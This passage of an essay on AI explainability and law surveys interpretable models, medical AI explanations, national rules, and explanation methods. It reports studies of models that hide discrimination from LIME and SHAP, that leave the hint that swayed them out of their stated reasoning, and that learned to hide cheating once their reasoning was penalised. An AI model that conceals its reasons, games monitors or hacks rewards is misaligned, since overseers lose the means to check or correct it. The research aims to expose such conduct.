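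*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes a more interpretable version of a similar network. This version came within 0.2 per cent of the original's accuracy on 55 datasets. Each prediction is a weighted average of past cases, and the user can see the weights. But a neural network still determines which past cases are similar, so a rejected loan applicant could learn which earlier borrowers counted against her but not why the network matched her with them.

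A model can also be called interpretable and still be hard to check. One popular type adds up values read from a curve for each feature and a contour map for each pair of features. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, objects that these maps are often too jagged to check against expert knowledge. Koike's smoother version performed almost as well on a diabetes dataset, scoring 0.824 against 0.831 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. It did worse on bicycle rentals, with a typical error of 66 against 49 for the jagged maps. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found no consistent winner for yes-or-no predictions. A law therefore could not sensibly prescribe one method, and developers would have to try several.

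Rudin's case is weaker for images and language. She accepts that complex networks dominate there, which she attributes to the low noise in these problems, since a photograph of a chair always shows a chair. Her group has built image classifiers that compare parts of a picture with parts of training examples, such as the head of a particular kind of sparrow, and she reported that they were about as accurate as ordinary networks. But *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025), which assessed three such designs, describes these models as not yet reliable enough for AI-assisted decisions.

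*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) presents a language model with 8 billion parameters from the company Guide Labs. An added layer breaks each prediction down into contributions from labelled concepts and an unlabelled remainder. On average, the model scored within about 10 per cent of open models of similar size trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The penalty for adding the layer did not grow with scale in the experiments. These results are promising, but people still cannot trace how the large network computes the concepts, and nobody has shown that the method works at the size of today's leading models.

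Rudin suggests two possible laws. The stronger would forbid a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are at the same task. The stronger law works only if somebody finds an interpretable model that performs as well, and regulators would need to settle what counts as interpretable and as equally accurate. Rudin warns that applying it too broadly could discourage companies from taking part. The weaker law avoids most of these problems, and regulators would learn from the reports how much accuracy would be lost by using an interpretable model. For credit and criminal risk scores, which use tabular data, compliance would cost little.

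### The 2017 debate and the pneumonia model

Other researchers think that interpretability is unnecessary if a system demonstrably works. The two sides debated on 7 December 2017 in Long Beach, California, at a symposium during NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, and Kilian Weinberger of Cornell argued that interpretability is not necessary. Patrice Simard and Rich Caruana, both of Microsoft, took the other side. The official listing, NeurIPS's *Debate with Yann LeCunn, Patrice Simard, and Rich Caruana* (2017), omits Weinberger. The symposium's proceedings, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), list Simard and Caruana among the organisers. The fullest record of the debate is a video.

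LeCun argued that testing is what matters. People took aspirin long before anyone knew how it worked, and researchers run drug trials in stages, which they can stop if too many patients are harmed. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, his reply in a separate dispute at the same conference, he likewise observed that inventions have almost always come before the theory that explains them.

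Caruana replied with a case from the 1990s, when researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. The neural networks were the most accurate, but a rule-based model was readable. One of its rules, quoted in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018), was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. Caruana's abstract for a later talk, AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, adds that people with asthma probably notice breathing trouble sooner. A hospital that treated them as low-risk could have withheld the care that was keeping them alive. The researchers chose a more transparent logistic regression over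 the neural networks, according to *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025).

This is a good objection to the usual kind of testing, in which developers hold back some past cases and check the model's predictions against them. The asthmatic patients in those records had also received intensive care, so the dangerous rule would have scored well. LeCun conceded that testers have to be careful. A trial in which the model's advice affected treatment could have exposed the fault, but patients might have died before it did.

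Readable models do not guarantee that someone will notice a mistake. Doctors spotted the asthma rule because it contradicted basic medical knowledge, and they could easily have missed a wrong rule that sounded sensible. But readable models sacrifice less accuracy than they did in the 1990s. Caruana and colleagues later built a pneumonia model that plots the effect of each factor. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) describes models of this type as competitive with neural networks when the data have a moderate number of meaningful features. The plots showed the asthma effect, and developers could correct it by adding data on the care patients had received.

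Supporters of interpretable models disagree about whether they are less accurate. In the 2018 talk *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black-Box Models*, Caruana said that the most accurate models are usually hard to understand. Rudin denies this for most tabular data. Researchers also disagree about whether interpretability is necessary. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), Kyunghyun Cho called it extremely useful but perhaps unnecessary, while Melanie Mitchell considered it essential for judging whether a system is trustworthy.

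### Should doctors use AI they cannot explain?

The philosopher Alex John London gave a fuller version of the aspirin argument in the *Hastings Center Report* in 2019. He adds that doctors are still unsure why lithium stabilises mood. Medical theories about why treatments work have often turned out to be wrong, so London trusts careful trials more than plausible mechanisms. He wants regulators to approve an AI system for a specific task once studies show it performs that task accurately, and to discourage other uses.

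The comparison holds only if AI systems go through trials as demanding as those for drugs. A model may also stop working when a hospital changes its equipment. Rudin cites a neural network that relied on the word "portable" printed on X-rays, which indicated the type of machine and nothing about the patient's lungs.

In *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2021, Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam warned that explanations could give doctors false confidence. A heat map may show that a model based its output on the relevant part of a lung, but not whether it detected a sign of disease there. A doctor may assume that it used the same evidence she would have used. Ghassemi and her colleagues recommended thorough testing, including on patients from other hospitals, and thought current explanation methods were more useful to developers than to doctors treating patients.

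The case for explanation in medicine rests on the patient's consent and the doctor's responsibility. Jens Christian Bjerring and Jacob Busch argue in *Philosophy & Technology* that a doctor who relies on a black box cannot tell the patient why it recommends a treatment, and so cannot help her weigh the advice against her own values. Aspirin raises this problem less, because a doctor who cannot explain how a drug works can still say why this patient needs it. A doctor who is answerable for mistakes also needs grounds for overruling the system. *Designing AI tools to advance health equity* argues that explanations matter even more in poorer countries, where doctors often lack further tests to confirm the AI's suggestions.

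In a randomised study published in *JAMA* in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations help clinicians catch a faulty AI system. They gave 457 hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some clinicians saw only the AI's predictions, while others also saw heat maps of the areas on the X-ray that had influenced those predictions. In some cases the researchers used a deliberately biased model, such as one that diagnosed pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0 per cent of the time.

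| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Normal AI, no explanation | +2.9 |
| Normal AI with heat map | +4.4 |
| Biased AI, no explanation | −11.3 |
| Biased AI with heat map | −9.1 |

The heat maps recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost because of the biased AI, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The study used written cases and one style of explanation, so another style might work better.

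Later results are mixed. A 2026 review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. They scored 82.5 per cent alone, 87.7 per cent with AI and 88.5 per cent with AI and heat maps. The gain from adding heat maps was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of the studies it covered as having a low risk of bias.

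Written explanations may do better. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* randomly assigned radiologists to receive different kinds of advice from GPT-4. Those who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were more accurate than those who saw only its diagnosis. A specialist can check written claims against the scan, even if those claims do not match how the model reached its answer. But *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* warns that a persuasive explanation of bad advice can create unwarranted trust. A hospital should therefore test an explanation with its own doctors before relying on it as a safeguard.

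A doctor can also question an AI tool without knowing how it works inside. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a 2026 guide, suggests seven questions to ask before trusting a tool, none of them about its internal workings. One is exactly what the model predicts. Asking that could have revealed the asthma error, because the pneumonia model predicted who would die after receiving the usual treatment, while the hospital needed to know who would be in danger without it.

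### Are people held to the same standard?

Doctors, judges and loan officers cannot fully explain their own judgements either. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), John Zerilli and colleagues argue that critics hold AI to an unrealistically high standard. People accept a judge's stated reasons, although psychologists have found that people often invent reasons after deciding and are unaware of their own biases. Zerilli and colleagues would require only the kind of reasons for an algorithm's decisions that people give each other for their own.

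Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh argue in a 2022 article in *AI & Society* for a double standard that, in some situations, demands more transparency from algorithms than from people. They apply the argument to automated transport. There are practical reasons to agree with them. A flawed model can repeat one mistake at every bank that licenses it, while a biased loan officer affects only her own customers. Engineers can also rerun a model with altered inputs or replace it with a simpler one, but they cannot do either with a human judge.

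These reasons justify examining algorithms more closely, but not preferring worse decisions made by humans. If an opaque system makes fewer mistakes than the officials it would replace, banning it harms the people those officials would misjudge.

### Laws that rely less on explanation

The United Kingdom has made it easier for organisations to automate decisions and relies more on people being able to challenge them. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in the British version of the GDPR. Since February 2026, organisations have been able to make solely automated decisions with significant effects on most legal grounds, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. They must give the person information about the decision and the same safeguards as the EU's Article 22, including human intervention. The person also keeps the right to information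 under Article 15. British courts may take account of the ruling in CK's case but do not have to follow it.

In 2020, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, and the Alan Turing Institute published *Explaining Decisions Made with AI*, which recommends explaining six matters: the reasons for a decision, who is responsible, the data used, fairness, safety and performance, and the system's impact. The guidance is not binding, and companies may find it hard to follow. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Explain yourself* (2025) warns that those building AI agents on black-box models may be unable to say why a system reached a result.

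The British approach depends heavily on the human reviewer. The clinicians in Jabbour's study were free to ignore the biased AI, but their accuracy still fell by 11 percentage points. A reviewer who sees only the model's output and a file may do no better, so the right to human intervention offers little protection unless reviewers have the time and information to reach their own conclusion.

China combines an individual right with disclosure to the state. Its Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, lets people demand an explanation of an automated decision that has a major influence on their rights and interests, and refuse a decision made solely by automated means. Separate rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, apply to providers whose services can shape public opinion or mobilise people. These providers must file details with the Cyberspace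 Administration, the internet regulator, within ten working days of launch. The filing includes the type of algorithm and the provider's own assessment of it, and the regulator publishes part of the filing. This duty helps the state control information at least as much as it protects users. Because it depends on influence over public opinion, it covers a popular video app but may not cover a bank's credit model.

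*Policy on the AI Exponential*, a 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, calls for compulsory testing of the most powerful AI models. Amodei takes aviation safety as his example. Any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power would have to be tested by a qualified third party. The tests would cover four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model's release if it found the risk unacceptable, and companies would have to report serious incidents promptly.

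Amodei's company would be subject to these rules and has a commercial interest in how legislators write them. His list does not require developers to explain a model's internal workings. It would not help someone in CK's position, because it covers dangers to the public rather than decisions about individuals. It also relies on testers choosing the right tests. A model that behaves dangerously only in conditions they did not create will pass, just as the asthma rule would have passed a check against hospital records.

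## Can explanations of large neural networks be faithful enough for law?

A faithful explanation could help where testing falls short. To explain a large neural network, developers can score how much each input affected the output, find a change to the input that would have reversed the output, ask a language model to explain its output, or examine the network's internal components. Researchers have found serious faults in all four methods, though how much some faults matter depends on the legal duty.

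### Scoring the inputs

Feature attribution gives each input a number for how far it pushed the output up or down. The best-known methods are LIME, from 2016, and SHAP, from 2017. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of an applicant's file and runs them through the model. It then fits a simple formula to the results, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original, and uses the formula's coefficients as the explanation.

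SHAP uses a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. It starts from a baseline, such as the average applicant, swaps in the real applicant's details one at a time, and records how much each one changes the score. These changes depend on the order of the swaps, so SHAP averages them over all possible orders.

Suppose a credit model gives the average applicant 60 points, but gives a woman with a low income and missed payments 30. An otherwise average applicant would get 50 with her income, or 55 with her missed payments. Her income lowers the score by 10 points if SHAP swaps it in first and by 25 if it goes second, so SHAP attributes the average, 17.5 points, to her income. The same calculation attributes 12.5 points to the missed payments, and the two figures add up to her 30-point shortfall.

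She could still wrongly conclude that raising her income to the average would gain her 17.5 points. It would gain her 25, because this model deducts extra points when both problems occur together. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes attaching a plain-language card to each explanation, stating what the reader can and cannot conclude from it. Its analysis of SHAP links the scores to the prediction only if the model has no strong interactions like the one between her two problems.

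SHAP may also produce different numbers, and even a different main reason, if the bank changes its settings to compare her with approved applicants instead of all applicants. LIME creates its altered copies partly at random, so two runs on the same file can give different explanations.

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argued in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that this ambiguity makes such methods unsuitable for legal disputes. A developer looking for bugs wants an accurate explanation, but a bank facing a discrimination claim may prefer a harmless one, and it can try several methods and settings and send whichever result suits it. An outsider who sees only the decision and the explanation can check little more than whether the two are consistent. With access to the model, the outsider could test its decisions directly and would hardly need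 the explanation.

Developers can also design a model to deceive explanation methods. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues built discriminatory models that detected the artificial inputs LIME and SHAP use and gave harmless outputs only for those. The explanations looked harmless, but the models still discriminated against real people.

Bordt and colleagues concluded that a legislature unwilling to leave the company this much discretion should ban black-box models, as Rudin proposes for some decisions. A less drastic option is for a regulator to fix the explanation method and the baseline in advance. This would stop a bank from picking whichever explanation suits it, but it would not prove that the method was faithful.

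In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) rated ten methods on properties such as faithfulness and stability, then weighted the ratings by how strongly they thought the Act requires each property. On a scale from 0 to 1, SHAP scored highest for all three sets of duties, with 0.80 for Article 86, 0.84 for Articles 13 and 14, and 0.76 for the technical documentation. LIME got the lowest possible mark for stability.

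These scores look more precise than they are. Sovrano and colleagues had ChatGPT produce first estimates, then revised them by reading the literature, and they warn that a high score does not prove compliance. SHAP's top marks for faithfulness apply to exact values, which usually take too much computation for a model with many inputs. None of the properties accounts for a bank choosing its own settings. SHAP is a reasonable tool for a company documenting or debugging its own model, but an American lender that uses it to find the principal reasons for a refusal would still have to confirm those reasons another way.

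### Finding what would have changed the decision

*Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed that organisations give counterfactual explanations for all automated decisions, favourable or not. In the same year, Wachter and Mittelstadt denied that the GDPR contained a right to explanation. To produce a counterfactual explanation, an algorithm looks for a small change to the inputs that would change the result. Anyone with access to the model can then verify the explanation by running it on the changed inputs, however complex the model is.

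Suppose a bank gives applicants 2 points for every £1,000 of income. It deducts 10 points for each missed payment and 12 for living in a certain postcode, and it lends to anyone with at least 50 points. An applicant who earns £30,000, has missed one payment and lives in that postcode gets 60 − 10 − 12 = 38.

| Change to her file | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38 | Refused |
| Income of £36,000 | 50 | Approved |
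| No missed payment | 48 | Refused |
| Different postcode | 50 | Approved |

A bank tells a rejected applicant that it would have lent to her if she had earned £36,000. This is true, and it gives her something to aim for, provided the bank does not change its model in the meantime. But she would also have got the loan if she had lived in a different postcode. If her postcode is home mainly to an ethnic minority, the bank's use of postcodes may be unlawful, and she will not learn of it from an explanation about her income.

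Suppose she earns £37,000 but a clerk entered the wrong figure. The income explanation would reveal the mistake immediately, but the postcode explanation would not.

Huang and Grote (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that a bank could catch wrong data more easily by showing applicants their files. They also consider a generally accurate model that wrongly flags a vegan as at risk of chronic fatigue because vegan diets often lack iron. He has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. Telling him that he would not have been flagged if he ate meat helps him only if he knows enough medicine to see why the pattern does not apply to him.

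One proposal is to let people put their own questions to the model. Kyle Behm, for example, could have asked whether a better personality test result would have got him an interview. One question may not be enough, because a model might reject a minority woman but accept the same applicant if she were both white and male. Changing only her race or only her sex would not change the decision, so neither test would reveal the bias. With n yes-or-no characteristics, there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations of changes to check, or 1,023 for ten characteristics.

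Unlimited questions would let people reconstruct the model or infer private data, so Huang and Grote would cap the number and provide case workers to help applicants choose which to ask. That would make counterfactual explanations much more expensive than they first appear. The answers need only show a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review.

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, doubt that a counterfactual can justify overturning a decision. If a trivial difference in income separates a refusal from an approval, the model has probably made a mistake near that threshold, but the mistake could be the approval. They identify three better grounds for reversal: wrong data about the person, important facts the model ignored, and conflicting predictions from other models with equally good support. Credit data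 often allow many equally accurate models, so the third ground could apply to many borderline applicants. They argue that the GDPR already gives people some rights to this evidence.

The EU court accepted that a counterfactual, which states how different personal data would have changed the result, could be enough to explain a credit profile. A counterfactual can faithfully meet the duty to explain even for a neural network, but a bank that chooses which counterfactual to send can still conceal the fact an applicant most needs. A national court could address this by asking for several, including some about characteristics the applicant cannot change.

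### Asking a language model for its reasons

Many language models write out their reasoning, often called thinking, before they give a final answer. This text is itself an output of the model and need not match whatever produced the answer. Sending it to the person affected would be convenient, but it might not be a faithful explanation.

To test whether a model explains its answers faithfully, researchers ask it a question and then repeat the question with a hint, such as a note that an expert favours option B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably changed the answer, and a faithful explanation would mention it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) analysed 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced a model with publicly available weights.

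| Where the model mentioned the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Thinking and final answer | 32.4% |
| Thinking only | 55.4% |
| Final answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

The final answers did not mention the hint in two-thirds of cases. The thinking mentioned it much more often, but the count relied on keywords, and a model can mention a hint without acknowledging that it followed it. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic counted only reasoning that acknowledged using the hint, and found it in 25 per cent of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek R1, both now old models.

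*Lie to Me* (2026) found that model families differed widely in how often they acknowledged hints, but all did so less often when the hint applied social pressure than when using it meant breaking a rule. This is a bad sign for any office where a manager's note in a file might sway the result.

A refusal letter based on a model's final answer could therefore easily omit the real reason. An auditor who can read the model's reasoning has a better chance of finding it, so a law that relies on stated reasons should require organisations to keep that reasoning. But penalising a model for what it writes there could backfire. In 2025, OpenAI researchers penalised a model during training for revealing plans to cheat in its reasoning, and it learned to cheat without mentioning them.

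The hint experiments work because the researchers planted the cause and knew what to look for. A bank doesn't know in advance which factors caused a model's decision. It can remove a factor it suspects and run the case again, but then it is relying on a counterfactual test rather than on the model's explanation.

### Tracing the computation

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to avoid this problem by examining the network directly. *The Urgency of Interpretability* (Amodei, 2025) describes a model that was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Researchers could see internal signals for Dallas activate one for Texas, which combined with the signal for "capital" to produce Austin. They call such a group of connected components a circuit. To find one, they typically replace a component's activity with its activity on a different prompt and check whether the output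 changes.

The AI Act requires technical documentation to include a system's "general logic", and a company might file a circuit as evidence of it. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, tested whether two competent analysts would file the same circuit. The test used GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, on the single task of completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name.

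Mahale varied seven choices analysts must make, including how to disable a component and how to measure the effect, using only options from published work. This gave 15,840 usable combinations. In 8,279 of them, no circuit passed the required threshold, leaving 7,561. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short regulatory statement about which layers of the network mattered most and how many components were involved.

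The probability that two randomly chosen settings produce different statements is

F = 1 − Σ n(n − 1) / N(N − 1)

where N is the number of settings that produced a statement, n is the number that produced a particular one, and the sum runs over all the different statements. F was 73.2 per cent. The most common statement, from 41.1 per cent of settings, located the behaviour in the early layers. The next most common, from 28.5 per cent, located it in the late layers. These were not two descriptions of one mechanism, because the circuits tended to succeed on different examples.

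Some of the disagreement came from differences in circuit size. Among circuits of the same size, statements differed in 27.5 per cent of pairs, compared with 42.3 per cent for randomly chosen circuits, so the method finds real information. Standardising the measure of success, the most influential of the seven choices, still left 59.4 per cent of pairs in disagreement.

Nobody knows whether the result holds for larger models or other tasks, and Mahale had planned but not yet run a replication on a second small model. The Act also does not require providers to say which layers matter, so a provider could describe its system's general logic without mentioning circuits. But the study is good evidence that a regulator should not accept a single circuit diagram as fact. Mahale proposes that companies list every defensible setting and report what share support the statement they filed.

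Peer-reviewed explanations can still contradict each other. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two reviewed studies that gave conflicting explanations of the same behaviour. A third study found both partly right, but their methods differed too much for a direct comparison. Lan and colleagues want shared standards for auditing such work.

Finding the right information inside a model may also not be enough to fix the model's errors. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave two language models 400 patient cases, of which 144 needed urgent attention. One, Qwen 2.5 7B, flagged only 65 of the 144. Yet a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity, ranked an urgent case above a harmless one 98.2 per cent of the time.

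The team tried to use such internal information to correct the mistakes. The most successful method pushed Qwen's activity towards the pattern seen when it recognized an emergency. This corrected 19 of the 79 missed cases but introduced errors in 4 of the 65 correct ones. Amplifying internal features associated with danger changed nothing. In Steerling-8B, a Guide Labs model built around labelled concepts, adjusting the relevant concepts worked no better than adjusting random ones.

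The gap between what the model represented and what it wrote is smaller than these figures suggest. The team scored answers by keyword, and a better scoring program raised Qwen's measured detection rate from 45 to 73 per cent. The probe's 98.2 per cent measures ranking, so it is not directly comparable with a detection rate. A probe can be useful even if nobody can repair the model. Basu and colleagues suggest using one to flag doubtful cases and send them to a person.

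### The dispute over frontier models

In April 2025, Amodei wanted something like an MRI scan for AI that would reveal most of a model's faults, including any tendency to deceive, and he bet that researchers would have one within five to ten years. Anthropic aimed to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. Amodei reported that its researchers had identified more than 30 million concepts in one medium-sized model, but he thought even a small model might contain a billion.

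He nevertheless opposed requiring companies to perform such scans at that stage, because it was unclear what a law should require. He preferred to make companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability before releasing a model. Anthropic hoped to profit from interpretability but would have had to comply with any mandate, so it had interests on both sides. Mahale's results support the objection to mandates, because a law that required only an account of a model's internal workings would let each company choose the analysis that produced the most favorable account.

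A month later, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that years of research had failed to provide insight into how AI behaves. They blamed the assumption that researchers can understand such a complex system by breaking it into small parts. They noted that Google DeepMind had just given lower priority to sparse autoencoders, a leading technique for separating a network's activity into recognisable concepts. If they meant that researchers had learned nothing, they went too far, since Amodei described an exercise in which some teams used interpretability tools to help find a fault that colleagues had planted in a model.

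Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, holds a position between the two. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) expected no current line of research to produce highly reliable safety checks for superintelligent systems. His doubts extended to methods that do not look inside the model, so they are not a reason to rely on tests alone. He recommended interpretability as one layer of defence among several. According to Wiblin, who interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Nanda considers the field's most ambitious vision "probably dead".

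In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda explained that his team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole models and was working on problems where it could measure success. One of his examples was Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet recognises that it is being tested, where adjusting the model's internal activity had worked better than more complex methods. Evidence about whether a model recognises tests could help a regulator judge how far to trust the results.

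Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) make the most recent case for interpretability research in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*. They list practical results, such as editing specific facts in a model, finding training data that harm its performance and predicting where it will fail. They want researchers to compare these methods with ordinary alternatives, and concede that prompting or further training often steers language models better.

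Orgad and colleagues are much less confident about regulation. A regulator may want proof that a model contains no dangerous mechanism, and they describe providing it as a largely unsolved problem, even when outsiders have full access to the model. Most interpretability methods need that access, which outsiders lack for most leading commercial models. A developer can already show a regulator a fault it has found inside its model, but failing to find one does not prove that the model is safe.
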